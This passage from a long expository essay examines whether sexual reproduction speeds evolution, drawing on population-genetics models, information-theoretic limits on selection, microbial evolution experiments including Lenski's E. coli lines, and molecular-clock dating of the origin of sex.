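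A large asexual population finds many useful mutations but loses most of them, a waste similar to the duplicated research that Jones allows for with his exponent λ. The advantage of sex therefore grows with N instead of multiplying the process rate by a fixed amount, and a comparison between two small populations might find no effect. Desai and Fisher also conclude that genes that raise the mutation rate help less in larger asexual populations. Such genes also change the process by the test in the previous section, so a change in the process can have little effect when something else limits the speed of evolution.

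Recombining populations face a similar limit, but at a much higher rate of adaptation. While a useful mutation spreads, it interferes with others nearby on the same chromosome, because recombination seldom separates close neighbours. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this interference limits adaptation to about one successful mutation per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome within which recombination occurs about once in a hundred generations. A genome of 2,000 centimorgans could therefore acquire about ten useful mutations per generation. Near the limit, the rate of adaptation increases in proportion to the length of the genetic map but hardly increases with the supply of mutations.

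*The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (2013) finds that even when interference is strong, fitness gained per unit of map length keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the rate at which mutations would succeed without interference. A logarithm appears even in Weissman and Barton's extreme case of complete recombination, where every individual draws each gene separately from the whole population. Sex therefore raises the level at which a larger population stops speeding up adaptation much, but does not remove it. Monogamy slows adaptation more than polygamy does, because all of a monogamous individual's offspring depend on the quality of one mate. The model is a best case, since it has no harmful mutations and the useful ones never run out.

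### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay published a simpler and more dramatic comparison in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, each organism has a genome of G sites, each either right or wrong, and its fitness is the number of right sites. The fraction of right sites, f, starts at one half. In every generation, the population produces twice as many offspring as the environment can hold, and the fitter half survive, which breeders call truncation selection.

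If fitness has a bell-shaped distribution and the fitter half of the population survives, the survivors' average fitness is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Progress therefore depends on how much variation in fitness the population can restore each generation.

Without sex, only mutation regenerates it. If each site mutates with probability m, an offspring has mG mutations on average, and in a steady state they give selection enough variation to add about √(mG) right sites per generation. But when more than half the sites are right, most mutations spoil something, and the average loss is 2mG(f − ½). The net gain is

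√(mG) − 2mG(f − ½).

A higher mutation rate raises both the gain and the loss, but the loss grows faster. At the best rate, the net gain is 1/(8(f − ½)) sites per generation, where f is the fraction of sites that are right. When three quarters of the sites are right, this is half a site per generation, however long the genome is.

With sex, each offspring takes every site at random from one of its two parents. Its expected score is the average of theirs, so reshuffling costs nothing on average. It still spreads the scores widely, much as the number of heads varies when one tosses G coins, and that spread grows as √G. The gain per generation works out at about

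0.62 √(G f(1 − f)).

For G = 10,000, the sexual population gains 31 correct sites per generation at the start and gets every site right after about 250 generations. The asexual population needs about 10,000 generations, even if it can reset its mutation rate to the best value in every generation. Specifying 10,000 two-way choices takes 10,000 bits, so the averages are 40 bits per generation with sex and 1 bit without. With 100 million sites, the average with sex rises to about 4,000 bits per generation, while the average without sex is still 1.

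There is a similar gap in how much mutation each population can tolerate. The asexual population can tolerate about 1.6 mutations per genome per generation and still keep 90% of 10,000 sites correct, while the sexual one can tolerate about 23. With 100 million sites, the asexual limit is still about 1.6, but the sexual limit rises to roughly 2,300.

Several assumptions carry these results:

- Every site adds to fitness independently of the others. Worden, whose own limit appears below, has objected that no actual organism is like this. If A helps only in the presence of B, recombination can break up the pair as easily as it creates it.
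- Selection ranks the whole population correctly. Where accidents cause most deaths, the survivors are closer to average and progress is slower.
- Sites recombine freely, as if each had its own chromosome. Real sites have neighbours, which is where Weissman and Barton's limit comes from.
- Both versions of every site are already present and common. Sex sorts this existing variation very fast, but once the right versions have taken over, further progress has to wait for new mutations.
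- The population is large enough not to lose good versions by accident.
- Sexual parents have as many offspring as asexual ones.

The fourth assumption matters most for a history of life. A speed of order √G describes a burst of adaptation after conditions change, while Weissman and Barton's model better describes the long run. Yudkowsky measured pace by how quickly new adaptations replace old ones after such a change, so the burst in MacKay's model is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

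### "One bit per generation"

The year before he proposed the thesis, Yudkowsky argued for a limit that would have undermined it. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) starts from the idea that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death or failure to reproduce. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a slight one may spread to thousands of individuals before it causes a death. In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them.

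He then calculated how much selection a species can sustain. If two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive to breed, one in eight is selected, which is 3 bits of selection. For mammals he estimated about 1 bit per generation, which all the genes under selection have to share. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million, so he concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases. At 2 bits each, these would fill 25 megabytes. He thought evolution had probably reached this bound within 100 million generations of the first many-celled organisms, and had since replaced old complexity instead of adding to it.

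Yudkowsky understood the speed limit to apply to sexual species too. If the limit were the same with and without sex, sex could hardly have started a period of faster evolution, at least for a population already near the limit.

Readers pointed Yudkowsky to MacKay's result, and he wrote a simulation to check his own. Each pair of parents had four offspring, and the better half of the population survived. The simulation did not reproduce his limit. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple the limit instead of doubling it, and the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation. He still held that evolution gains information slowly, since nobody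 sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation and a dog is not obviously more complex than a dinosaur. Those observations are compatible with a much higher limit, since evolution may not have reached it.

The idea of a one-bit limit was much older. De Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, trace it to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who showed that the number of deaths needed to establish a new gene variant does not depend on how strongly selection favours it. Motoo Kimura then equated this number of deaths with the information gained. This equality holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit of typically a small fraction of a bit per generation and argued that it covered sexual species too. But he assumed that each organism's chance of survival depends only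 on its own genes, whereas in MacKay's model organisms compete and survival depends on how they rank against each other.

### Why the limits differ

A later proof explains much of the disagreement. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines the information added by selection as a measure of how far selection shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes from what they would be without it. If selection reliably fixes the bases at n sites and leaves the others to chance, the genome has gained 2n bits. Information can be measured this way for the make-up of a whole population, a single genome or a trait. The amount stays the same or shrinks at each step from population to genome to trait, because selection can specify a trait only through genes, and genes only through the population that has them.

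They then prove that the information gained by the population in one generation is at most

k · N · ⟨C⟩.

Here N is the population size, ⟨C⟩ is the average cost of selection, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The cost is the average of w log₂ w over parents and non-parents, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, the cost is 1 bit.

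This is Yudkowsky's 1 bit, but it applies to each choice of a parent. A generation involves N such choices without sex and 2N with it, so the ceiling for a population of 1,000 is 1,000 or 2,000 bits per generation, respectively.

The older limits were much lower because they came from models that left out chance. Suppose that one individual in 1,000 has a useful variant. By luck alone, the variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. Selection could make this certain by letting only that individual reproduce, which would gain about 10 bits at a selection cost of about 10. Weak selection, which changes the odds only slightly, is far more efficient and can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Most of the cost of strong selection goes into making a variant spread faster, which doesn't affect the final outcome.

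MacKay's sexual population benefits from weak selection in this way. Selection produces the initial gain of 31 sites by raising the frequency of the right version at each of 10,000 sites by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Hledík and colleagues show how loose the upper limit is by considering a population of 10,000 and a selection cost of only 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, enough in principle for selection to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions may have undone earlier adaptation.

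The upper bounds for populations with and without recombination differ only by a factor of 2, so the bounds alone give little support for an advantage of sex. The two kinds of population differ more in how close they can get to their bounds. In simulations of 10,000 sites, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost.

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins asks how much information a genome can hold despite mutation, and uses a thought experiment to define that information. Alice, an imprisoned geneticist, can send messages only by choosing which fruit flies to breed. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The information in the genome is whatever Bob can learn from it about Alice's choices. He may catch only one fly because each animal must contain the instructions for building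 itself, and information spread across a population would not help to build any one animal.

For a mutation rate of u per site, Alice can send at most on the order of 1/u² bits with sex and (log N)/u bits without it. The figure with sex agrees with Wei Dai's simulation. Reaching this limit requires a very long genome in which selection only slightly biases each site, so that the message is spread over many sites. An asexual population could match it only if its size were exponential in 1/u, which Watkins considers infeasible. The analysis assumes that an offspring can draw each site from a different parent, but simulations with two parents gave only a somewhat lower capacity.

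At Yudkowsky's error rate of one in 100 million, 1/u² is 10^16, far more than the roughly 3 × 10^9 bases in the human genome. Mutation would then not limit the information in the genome, although strong selection and interactions between genes could still make the limit much lower.

| Limit | What counts as information | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura, Worden | how unlikely the selected genes or traits are by chance | at most the cost of selection, about 1 bit per generation | the same, according to Worden |
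| MacKay | right versions of sites across the population | about 1 bit per generation | of order √G bits per generation |
| Watkins | what one genome reveals about past selection | of order (log N)/u bits held | of order 1/u² bits held |
| Hledík and colleagues | how far selection shifts the odds of each outcome | at most N⟨C⟩ bits per generation | at most 2N⟨C⟩ bits per generation |

### Counting information when genes interact

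The usual way to estimate the information in a real genome is to count the sites where selection removes changes and allow 2 bits for each. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, note that at least 7% of the human genome is under such selection, which would give 49 megabytes. That is already about twice Yudkowsky's bound. But they argue that the count is unreliable when genes interact. The best-known published measure, by Christoph Adami and Nicolas Cerf, works in much the same way as this site count.

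In one model, a population starts with a random genome and improves by single mutations until no single change helps. If sites act independently, as in MacKay's model, about three quarters of them change, and the final genome is the best of all possible sequences. But if every site affects the value of every other, a population with a genome of 5 million sites stops improving after only about 17 useful mutations. Any further single change would do harm, so selection protects every site. The usual count therefore gives 10 million bits of information, even though almost the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start.

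Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead. Suppose we know how well every possible type of organism would reproduce in some place, but not which type lives there. The theory of natural selection implies that some types are more likely than others, and reproductive information is how much this reduces our uncertainty. The measure can be based on traits instead of genes and can apply to groups, so it might eventually allow comparisons across major transitions. However, it needs far more data than counting sites does.

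Real genomes fall somewhere between the extremes of independent sites and strongly interacting ones, which affects both how much sex speeds up evolution and how bits are counted. MacKay's figures assume independent sites. When interactions are strong, useful mutations soon run out for sexual and asexual populations alike, and recombination may separate genes that work well only together. Experimenters avoid part of the problem by measuring how fast sexual and asexual populations improve, which doesn't require counting bits.

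### Why sex spread in the first place

None of these models explains how sex began. They compare whole populations after many generations, but the first organisms to recombine had to leave more descendants than their neighbours within a few generations. The Fisher–Muller advantage is also negligible in small populations, where one beneficial mutation takes over before the next appears.

Sex also has immediate disadvantages. In a species whose males contribute only genes, a mother with two surviving offspring has on average one daughter. A mutant that reproduces without males has two daughters, so her line doubles relative to the others each generation. Starting from one in a million, it would make up half the females in about 20 generations. Early sexual cells probably avoided this disadvantage, because partners of equal size contribute equally to the offspring. But they still had to find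 a partner and spend time fusing and dividing, they risked picking up parasitic genes, and they broke up combinations of genes that had worked well in their parents.

Fast adaptation can sometimes make up for such disadvantages quickly. In MacKay's example with 10,000 sites, an outstanding individual might be three standard deviations, or about 117 sites, above the average. If she founded an asexual line, the sexual population would catch up with it in about four generations, too soon for the line to take over a large population. But this depends on intense selection and abundant variation. In a well-adapted species under steady conditions, the sexual population improves too slowly to catch up in time.

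Much of the theory of how recombination evolves is about whether "modifiers", genes that change how much recombination occurs, will spread. Weissman and Barton note that this work has dealt mostly with harmful mutations and has left the rate of adaptation implicit. A modifier benefits from a good combination of genes only while it is in the same genome, and the recombination it causes tends to separate them, so the population may keep the benefit after the modifier has lost it.

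Sex may have spread at first for a reason unrelated to its later effect on the speed of evolution. For example, a cell that pairs its chromosomes can use one copy to repair breaks in the other, which benefits the cell immediately.

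## Laboratory experiments on sex, mutation rates and evolvability

Experimenters can use microbes to compare populations that differ only in whether they recombine, as the models do. Yeast is especially convenient because it can reproduce by simple division or by mating, and a culture goes through about ten generations a day. In most of these experiments, recombination speeds adaptation, but only under some conditions and by far less than MacKay's model suggests. In other experiments, populations have evolved new mutation rates, which also changes how variants arise.

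### Yeast with and without mating

McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, followed six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast for about 1,000 generations. Each population descended from a single clone and had an effective size of about 100,000 cells. All of them usually reproduced by simple division, but the sexual populations also mated every 90 generations, eleven times in all. Each sexual population had two halves of opposite mating type, which the experimenters mixed so that cells fused in pairs. They then starved the fused cells, which made them divide into spores with reshuffled genes. Drugs and missing nutrients killed nearly all the cells that had skipped a step.

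The experimenters checked whether mating had affected adaptation through something other than recombination. The sexual lines spent four days forming spores while the asexual lines waited at 17°C, but neither kind of line was better adapted to either treatment. The treatments did not change the number of mutations. Sexual populations were grown in two halves, which might have given them a larger effective size, so the experimenters also grew asexual populations in two halves and mixed them every 90 generations. These adapted no faster than unmixed ones. In the equation, effort N was the same, so the difference was in the process rate r.

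The sexual populations gained significantly more fitness, although no population ended more than about 20% fitter than its ancestor. To find out why the sexual populations gained more, the experimenters sequenced DNA from four populations of each kind every 90 generations. They detected about 44 new mutations per population. In the asexual populations, mutations rose and fell in frequency in groups, because all the mutations in a lineage were inherited together. Some groups became common and then vanished when a fitter lineage overtook them. Mutations that altered a protein were about as likely to take over as mutations that altered none, so many must have spread only because they were in the same lineage as beneficial mutations. In the sexual populations, most mutations rose or fell independently. Fewer took over, and nearly all of those altered a protein.

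The experimenters then crossed evolved cells with the ancestor, which put each mutation into many different genomes, and tracked which mutations became more common over 70 generations. Every group of mutations that had taken over an asexual population contained at least one useful mutation, but some also contained clearly harmful ones. They identified no harmful mutation that had taken over a sexual population. One apparent exception, in the gene *MET2*, did harm in the ancestor but helped in the evolved cells where it had spread. Recombination therefore helped in both ways that theory predicts, by bringing useful mutations together and by separating them from harmful ones.

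This is good evidence for claim (d) in one case, at equal effort and from the same starting point. More mutations took over in the asexual populations even though they improved less, which is a reason not to measure the pace of evolution by counting changes in DNA.

### When recombination helps, and by how much

The benefit of sex depends on how many useful mutations are available. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared sexual and asexual yeast that both starved and formed spores. They had deleted two genes from the asexual yeast so that its spores were exact copies of the parent cell. After 300 generations and eleven rounds of spore formation, the sexual populations had adapted further than the asexual ones to a stressful environment (37°C with added salt). At 30°C without the salt, neither kind improved measurably.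 Goddard and other colleagues had found the same contrast in 2005. The yeast already grew well in the mild conditions, so there were few useful mutations for recombination to combine. Parée and Teotónio, in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, describe two other experiments in mild conditions, one in which sex helped and one in which it lowered average fitness.

The benefit of sex also depends on population size. In a study published in 2002, the biologist Nick Colegrave grew a single-celled green alga without sex for 150 generations in populations of different sizes. He then put samples through eight rounds of mating and let them evolve for another 50 generations, all at the same population size. The sexual lines ended about 10% fitter on average than asexual controls. Those from the largest populations benefited most, and those from the smallest hardly at all,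 as the theory of clonal interference predicts. Parée and Teotónio note, however, that in a virus that infects bacteria, small populations also benefited from genetic mixing, probably because chance events in small populations can make selected genes interfere with each other more.

Colegrave's asexual lines also provide the kind of test Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 for his guess about population size. Their effective population sizes ranged from 15,000 to 5.5 million. Adaptation over 250 generations rose roughly as N^0.19, so a population ten times as large adapted only about 1.5 times as far. In Jones's version of the equation, this would be a λ of about 0.19, which implies much duplicated or wasted search. The lines showed no sign of the ceiling Yudkowsky expected, though natural populations of microbes can be far larger than these.

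Some bacteria can pass DNA to a neighbour through direct contact (conjugation), though they do not mate as yeast does. In a 2007 experiment by Tim Cooper, *Escherichia coli* populations that could conjugate adapted faster than those that could not, and a particular useful mutation spread faster in them. The advantage was greater when the mutation rate was higher.

Peabody, Li and Kao (2017), in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, also varied the environment. They used an asexual strain and a strain in which any cell could exchange genes with any other, and could raise the mutation rate of both by adding a sugar. For the environments, they chose two antibiotics and one unfamiliar food because earlier work suggested that bacteria adapt to each differently.

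| Challenge | Expected way of adapting | Effect of recombination | Effect of a higher mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic | many small improvements | resistance rose faster once it began to rise | little effect without recombination; with it, an earlier start |
| Trimethoprim, an antibiotic | one mutation after another in a single gene | no significant effect | resistance began to rise earlier |
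| Glycerol as the only food | a few large improvements | faster final growth, if the mutation rate was also high | growth rate levelled off sooner |

The experimenters were surprised that recombination helped on glycerol, because they had expected a few strong mutations to make it less useful there. In one population, mutations in two genes, *glpK* and *cyaA*, had probably arisen in separate cells and come together by conjugation. When the experimenters put both mutations into an unevolved cell, it grew no faster than a cell with the *glpK* mutation alone. But a cell that also had a third mutation, which had spread through the same population, grew faster than a cell with any two of the three. Whether combining two mutations helps can thus depend on the rest of the genome.

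Recombination failed to speed adaptation in a 1997 experiment by Valeria Souza, Paul Turner and Richard Lenski. They started with *E. coli* populations that had adapted to a glucose medium for 7,000 generations, and repeatedly added donor bacteria that could pass on genes but not grow. Turner (1995) reported in *Associations between bacteria and conjugative plasmids* that bacteria with mixed genomes became common and sometimes replaced all others. Yet over 1,000 generations, these populations adapted no faster than populations without donors, despite having much more genetic variation. A likely reason is that the donors came from a different strain that had not adapted to the medium, so the new genes they introduced were seldom better. In yeast, by contrast, mating combined mutations that selection was already favouring.

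Existing variation can be valuable when it suits the environment. Kosheleva and Desai (2018), in *Recombination alters the dynamics of adaptation on standing variation*, crossed two very different strains of yeast and started 72 populations from their varied descendants. Some had sex every 40 generations, some every 120 and some never. Without sex, the fittest combinations of genes present at the start soon took over, variation disappeared and adaptation nearly stopped. Among populations with one copy of each chromosome, the asexual ones gained 1–2% in fitness over 960 generations. The sexual ones gained about 0.004% per generation, or roughly 4% in total, and were still improving at the end.

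That comparison leaves out asexual lines whose whole genome doubled. This happened in 6 of the 12 asexual lines that began with one set of chromosomes, and it always raised fitness by a large amount. In one population that Kosheleva and Desai examined closely, the advantage was about 4%. Excluding these lines from the main analysis makes the advantage of sex look larger than it would be across all the lines.

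All of these gains are far smaller than the factor of 40 in MacKay's model with 10,000 sites, which recombine freely in every generation. The yeast had sex at most once every 25 generations in the experiments that Parée and Teotónio review. Each round of sex produces about six exchanges per chromosome, so a population that mates every 90 generations averages about one exchange per chromosome every 15 generations. Kosheleva and Desai found no measurable further benefit from more frequent sex, but they had too few populations to rule one out.

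### Lenski's experiment and the slowing of fitness gains

Lenski's long-term experiment comes close to testing claim (b), that products accelerate even while the process stays the same. In the late 1980s he started 12 populations of *E. coli* on the glucose medium, and his laboratory has since moved a sample of each to fresh medium every day. The bacteria do not exchange genes, and the daily dilution keeps population size roughly constant. Researchers can also thaw frozen ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. The populations had gone through more than 68,000 generations by the time McDonald published *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019).

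Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that the bacteria were about 30% fitter than their ancestors after 2,000 generations and about 80% fitter after 50,000. Their average gain fell from about 15 percentage points per thousand generations in the first 2,000 to about one per thousand after that. In 2013 Lenski's team found that a power law, which keeps rising but ever more slowly, fitted the data better than a curve that levels off at a maximum. McDonald notes that twenty years earlier a biologist might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

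The slow-down is large in terms of the equation. Suppose that relative fitness after t generations is (1 + bt)^a. The two figures above fit this curve if a is about 0.10 and b about 0.006. If A is relative fitness and N and r are constant, then φ = 1 − 1/a, or about −9. This value depends on how A is measured, because the tenth power of fitness would have risen at a nearly steady rate. But on the ordinary measure, claim (b) is false for these populations, since fitness kept rising but more and more slowly, even though the process was steady.

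Fitness gains may slow because the most useful mutations spread first, or because each mutation helps a fitter cell less. Biologists call the second possibility diminishing-returns epistasis, where epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on other mutations. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between models of how mutations interact, and that even models with no direct interactions can produce one. Genetic engineering provides more direct evidence. McDonald reports that when researchers put the same useful mutations into less fit and fitter bacteria or yeast, the mutations helped the fitter cells less, and that this included mutations from Lenski's experiment.

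A defender of claim (b) can object that a flask of glucose offers few new ways of living, so one product has little chance to make others possible. The experiment did produce one striking case of a product making another possible. The medium contains citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* cannot use for food when oxygen is present. Some of the bacteria evolved the ability to use it, but the mutations responsible worked only in cells that already had certain other mutations, which were acquired during the first 20,000 generations and had no apparent connection with citrate. One product can therefore make another possible even while a population's average fitness is rising ever more slowly, and a fitness curve may not show it.

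### Populations that raised their own mutation rates

Some populations in Lenski's experiment evolved much higher mutation rates, so the process of innovation did not stay entirely fixed. Such "mutators" usually arise when a cell loses a gene for repairing DNA. Most of the extra mutations are harmful, but occasionally one is useful, and in an asexual lineage the broken repair gene spreads along with it. This is an exception to the argument that selection cannot favour a change of process for its later benefits, because the gene that produced the benefit is still in the same genome when the benefit comes.

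Mutation rates can also come back down. The experiment's website, The LTEE, describes a mutator population whose rate fell only partway back to the ancestral rate, and explains why. A cell that mutates 100 times as fast as its ancestor could halve its rate and so halve its burden of harmful mutations. It would still produce 50 times as many useful mutations as a cell that had returned to the ancestral rate. Selection can therefore favor the intermediate rate while a population is still adapting.

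A higher mutation rate does not speed up adaptation proportionally. Gray and Goddard raised the mutation rate of some of their yeast about tenfold by deleting a repair gene. In the stressful environment, sexual populations adapted equally far with and without the extra mutations, while asexual populations seemed to adapt less far with them. The extra mutations were of little use to asexual cells, probably because useful mutations were more often stuck in genomes with harmful ones. A higher mutation rate did help Peabody and colleagues' asexual bacteria on glycerol, which reached their first plateau in growth after about 60 generations instead of 90, and a second after 150 instead of 225.

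### Selection for the ability to switch

A high mutation rate across the whole genome is a crude way to improve evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation, because it also damages genes that don't need to change. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether selection could direct mutation to where it was needed.

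The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can live in two ways in an unshaken tube. Cells that overproduce cellulose form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once a mat exists, cells that make no cellulose do well in it, but they use up the oxygen, which gives the advantage back to mat-formers. Each round of the experiment began with a single cell type and lasted three or six days. If the other type had appeared by mutation, the experimenters used one colony of it to start the next round. If they found none, that lineage died out and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

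In one group, a lineage evolved a gene that mutated back and forth between the two states. The experimenters identified more than 500 mutations and put them in order, which let them reconstruct how this happened:

1. At first the bacteria switched through mutations in many different genes. Some of these mutations were hard to undo, and lineages that had them tended to die out.
2. The surviving lineages came to rely mostly on one gene, whose protein holds down cellulose production. Mutations that weakened the protein produced mat-formers. Later mutations compensated by making cells read the gene more often, which switched cellulose production off again. By the end of this sequence, cells were reading the gene 30 times as often as their ancestor had.
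3. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to errors. A seven-letter sequence near the start of the gene became more likely to appear twice after copying.
4. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garbled the rest of the gene and disabled it. This produced mat-formers. Losing the extra copy repaired the gene and reversed the switch.
5. Repeated sequences are themselves easy to miscopy. One extra copy raised the error rate in the gene about 150-fold above its level just before the duplication, and five extra copies brought it to more than 10,000 times the original rate.

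Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next round as cells that had switched through any other mutation. As such switches became common, the share of lineages that went extinct each round fell from 26% to 10%. The mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise.

The repeat also helped the bacteria to improve in other ways. When cells stopped forming mats through a change in the repeat, 21% of the switches came with mutations elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of switches by other means. In one lineage, two of these mutations together raised its fitness as a mat-former by about 40%. The mutations were probably more common because a lineage that switches early in a round has more time left to adapt to its new conditions. This is a small example of claim (d), in which a change in how variants arise speeds up adaptation unrelated to that change.

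Yudkowsky explained the rarity of such changes by pointing out that selection has no foresight. Foresight was unnecessary in this experiment because every mutation on the way to the repeat gave its cell the state required in that round. Selection among cells favoured each switch, and selection among lineages favoured those that switched in a way that let them switch again. The bacteria became much better at returning to two states they had already reached, whereas sex can speed adaptation to conditions that a lineage has never met.

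The experimenters' rules made selection among lineages unusually strong. Every lineage had to switch between the same two targets in every round, and the experimenters replaced each one that failed with a copy of one that succeeded. Without those replacements, all four groups would have died out early. Barnett and colleagues call the regime "contrived", but argue that bacteria that must repeatedly evade a host's immune system face something similar, and some of those bacteria have comparable repeats. In a further test, they allowed only 24 hours per switch and used populations 30 times smaller. Lineages that first switched by losing their extra copy all died out in the next round, and the survivors ended with an average of eight extra copies.

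Only one of the four groups evolved the specialised gene. In two others, lineages took over after losing a DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates throughout the genome by factors of about 300 and 350. The fourth died out. Within 80 rounds, then, three of the four groups had changed how their variants arose, so claim (c) cannot be true of modest changes of process that selection strongly rewards.

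### From a flask to hundreds of millions of years

A difference in how fast sexual and asexual populations adapt over the first thousand generations need not last for 100 million. An animal lineage with one generation a year goes through that many in 100 million years, about 1,500 times as many as Lenski's bacteria had completed by 2019 and 100,000 times as many as McDonald and colleagues' yeast. In *The ecology and genetics of fitness in Chlamydomonas. VIII*, Colegrave, Kaltz and Bell (2002) followed algae after a single round of sex. The sexual populations started out less fit than the asexual ones, then overtook them, and finally the two were equally fit. If asexual lineages always catch up, sex changes when adaptations arrive but not which ones. But an early lead could grow if each adaptation makes others possible. The experiments with repeated sex ended too soon to show which happens.

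Yeast also differs from early life. It inherited its machinery for mating and reshuffling genes from sexual ancestors, and its genes have had a very long time to become compatible with recombination. Switching that machinery off shows how much it benefits modern yeast, but the first cells to recombine may have benefited much less, or may have suffered more from broken combinations of genes.

The experimenters also fixed the food and temperature and usually kept out other species, so the populations had little to discover and mostly refined abilities they already had. Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, came a little closer to natural conditions with rotifers, which are microscopic animals. They mixed rotifers adapted to salty water with others adapted to scarce food, and put them in water that was both salty and poor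 in food. The mixed populations improved within 60 days, while populations descended from only one of the two groups did not. But the experiment had no asexual populations for comparison, and both useful abilities existed before it began.

Sex might matter most for rare innovations like the use of citrate, which depend on several earlier mutations. Recombination could bring those mutations together sooner, or it could keep breaking them up. To find out, experimenters would have to run sexual and asexual populations for tens of thousands of generations, with enough of each to compare how often such innovations appear.

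## Fossils and genomes: did evolution speed up after sex?

Laboratory experiments on sex cover thousands of generations, while fossils and the genomes of living species provide evidence about more than three billion years. Under claim (d), evolution should have become faster after sex appeared if sex improved the process as much as the models suggest. The dates show no such speed-up. Sexual eukaryotes existed by about 1.7 billion years ago, and the number of fossil species then stayed low for roughly another billion years. This is evidence against the claim but does not refute it, because nobody has a comparable record from before sex, and several other factors could have slowed evolution.

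### When sex arose

No known fossil preserves the first sexual cells, so biologists work backwards from living species. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* describes that ancestor from the features its descendants share. It had the genes for meiosis and could reproduce with or without sex, so sex must be at least as old as this ancestor. It also had a nucleus, mitochondria, an internal skeleton and introns, which are non-coding stretches of DNA inside genes.

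*Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) puts the ancestor between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. The study compared 62 genes across living groups using a relaxed molecular clock, which converts differences between gene sequences into time. The clock is calibrated with fossils of known age and allows the rate of change to vary from branch to branch. Earlier estimates ranged from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago, so the date depends heavily on the choice of genes, fossils and model.

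The same team dated steps in the evolution of the eukaryotic cell. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident and keep both copies, which then change separately. If both copies are found across eukaryotes, the duplication happened before their last common ancestor, and the team can estimate how long before from the difference between the copies. Kay and colleagues found 135 gene families they could date this way, 95 from the archaeal host cell and 40 from bacteria.

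The host's lineage split from its closest known relatives about three billion years ago. Genes for the cell's skeleton, internal membranes and nucleus then began to duplicate. Genes from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion began to duplicate by about 2.2 billion years ago, which suggests that it was already living inside the host. By then, 85% of the dated duplications in archaeal genes had happened. Much of the complexity of eukaryotic cells therefore seems to be older than the mitochondrion, which counts against the explanation Szathmáry reported for the rise of eukaryotes, that energy from mitochondria made complex cells possible.

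Kay and colleagues think bacterial genes contributed to meiosis. If so, sex in its present form probably arose between about 2.2 and 1.7 billion years ago. The evidence is indirect, and simpler kinds of genetic exchange could be much older, since some living archaea fuse and recombine. The date of a gene duplication is also only the earliest time the two copies could have taken on their present roles, and many estimates of these dates span several hundred million years.

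The best-known early fossil of a sexual organism, *Bangiomorpha*, is much younger. This thread-like organism from Arctic Canada lived about 1.05 billion years ago. Tremblay (2026), in *A link to the past*, reports that its pattern of cell division, the holdfast that anchored it and its reproductive structures identify it as a red alga. *The first plastid genome of a filamentous taxon ‘Bangia’ sp. OUCPT-01* cites such fossils as evidence of sexual reproduction. But *Divergence time estimates and the evolution of major lineages* notes that several simpler red algae look much the same, and according to *Multigene phylogeny and cell evolution of chromist infrakingdom Rhizaria*, there is no compelling evidence that *Bangiomorpha* was not a bacterium. This dispute has little effect on the date for the origin of sex, which is based on the last common ancestor.

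An older, disputed fossil matters more. Bengtson, Sallstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional preservation of cellular and subcellular structures*, described threadlike fossils from India, about 1.6 billion years old, as probable red algae. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, put the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes at about 1.78 billion years ago in their main estimate. Adding the Indian fossil moved that date to 2.05 billion years ago.

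The oldest animal fossils compiled in *Quantifying the global biodiversity of Proterozoic eukaryotes* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) are 574 million years old. Animals must have originated earlier, but molecular clock estimates of how much earlier vary.

| Event | Billion years ago | Range in earlier studies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host lineage splits from other archaea | 3.05–2.79 | 2.90–2.09 | molecular clock |
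| Mitochondrial lineage splits from other bacteria | 2.37–2.13 | 2.70–0.91 | molecular clock |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes, with meiosis | 1.80–1.67 | 2.39–0.95 | molecular clock |
| *Bangiomorpha* | about 1.05 | 1.27–0.72 | dated rocks |
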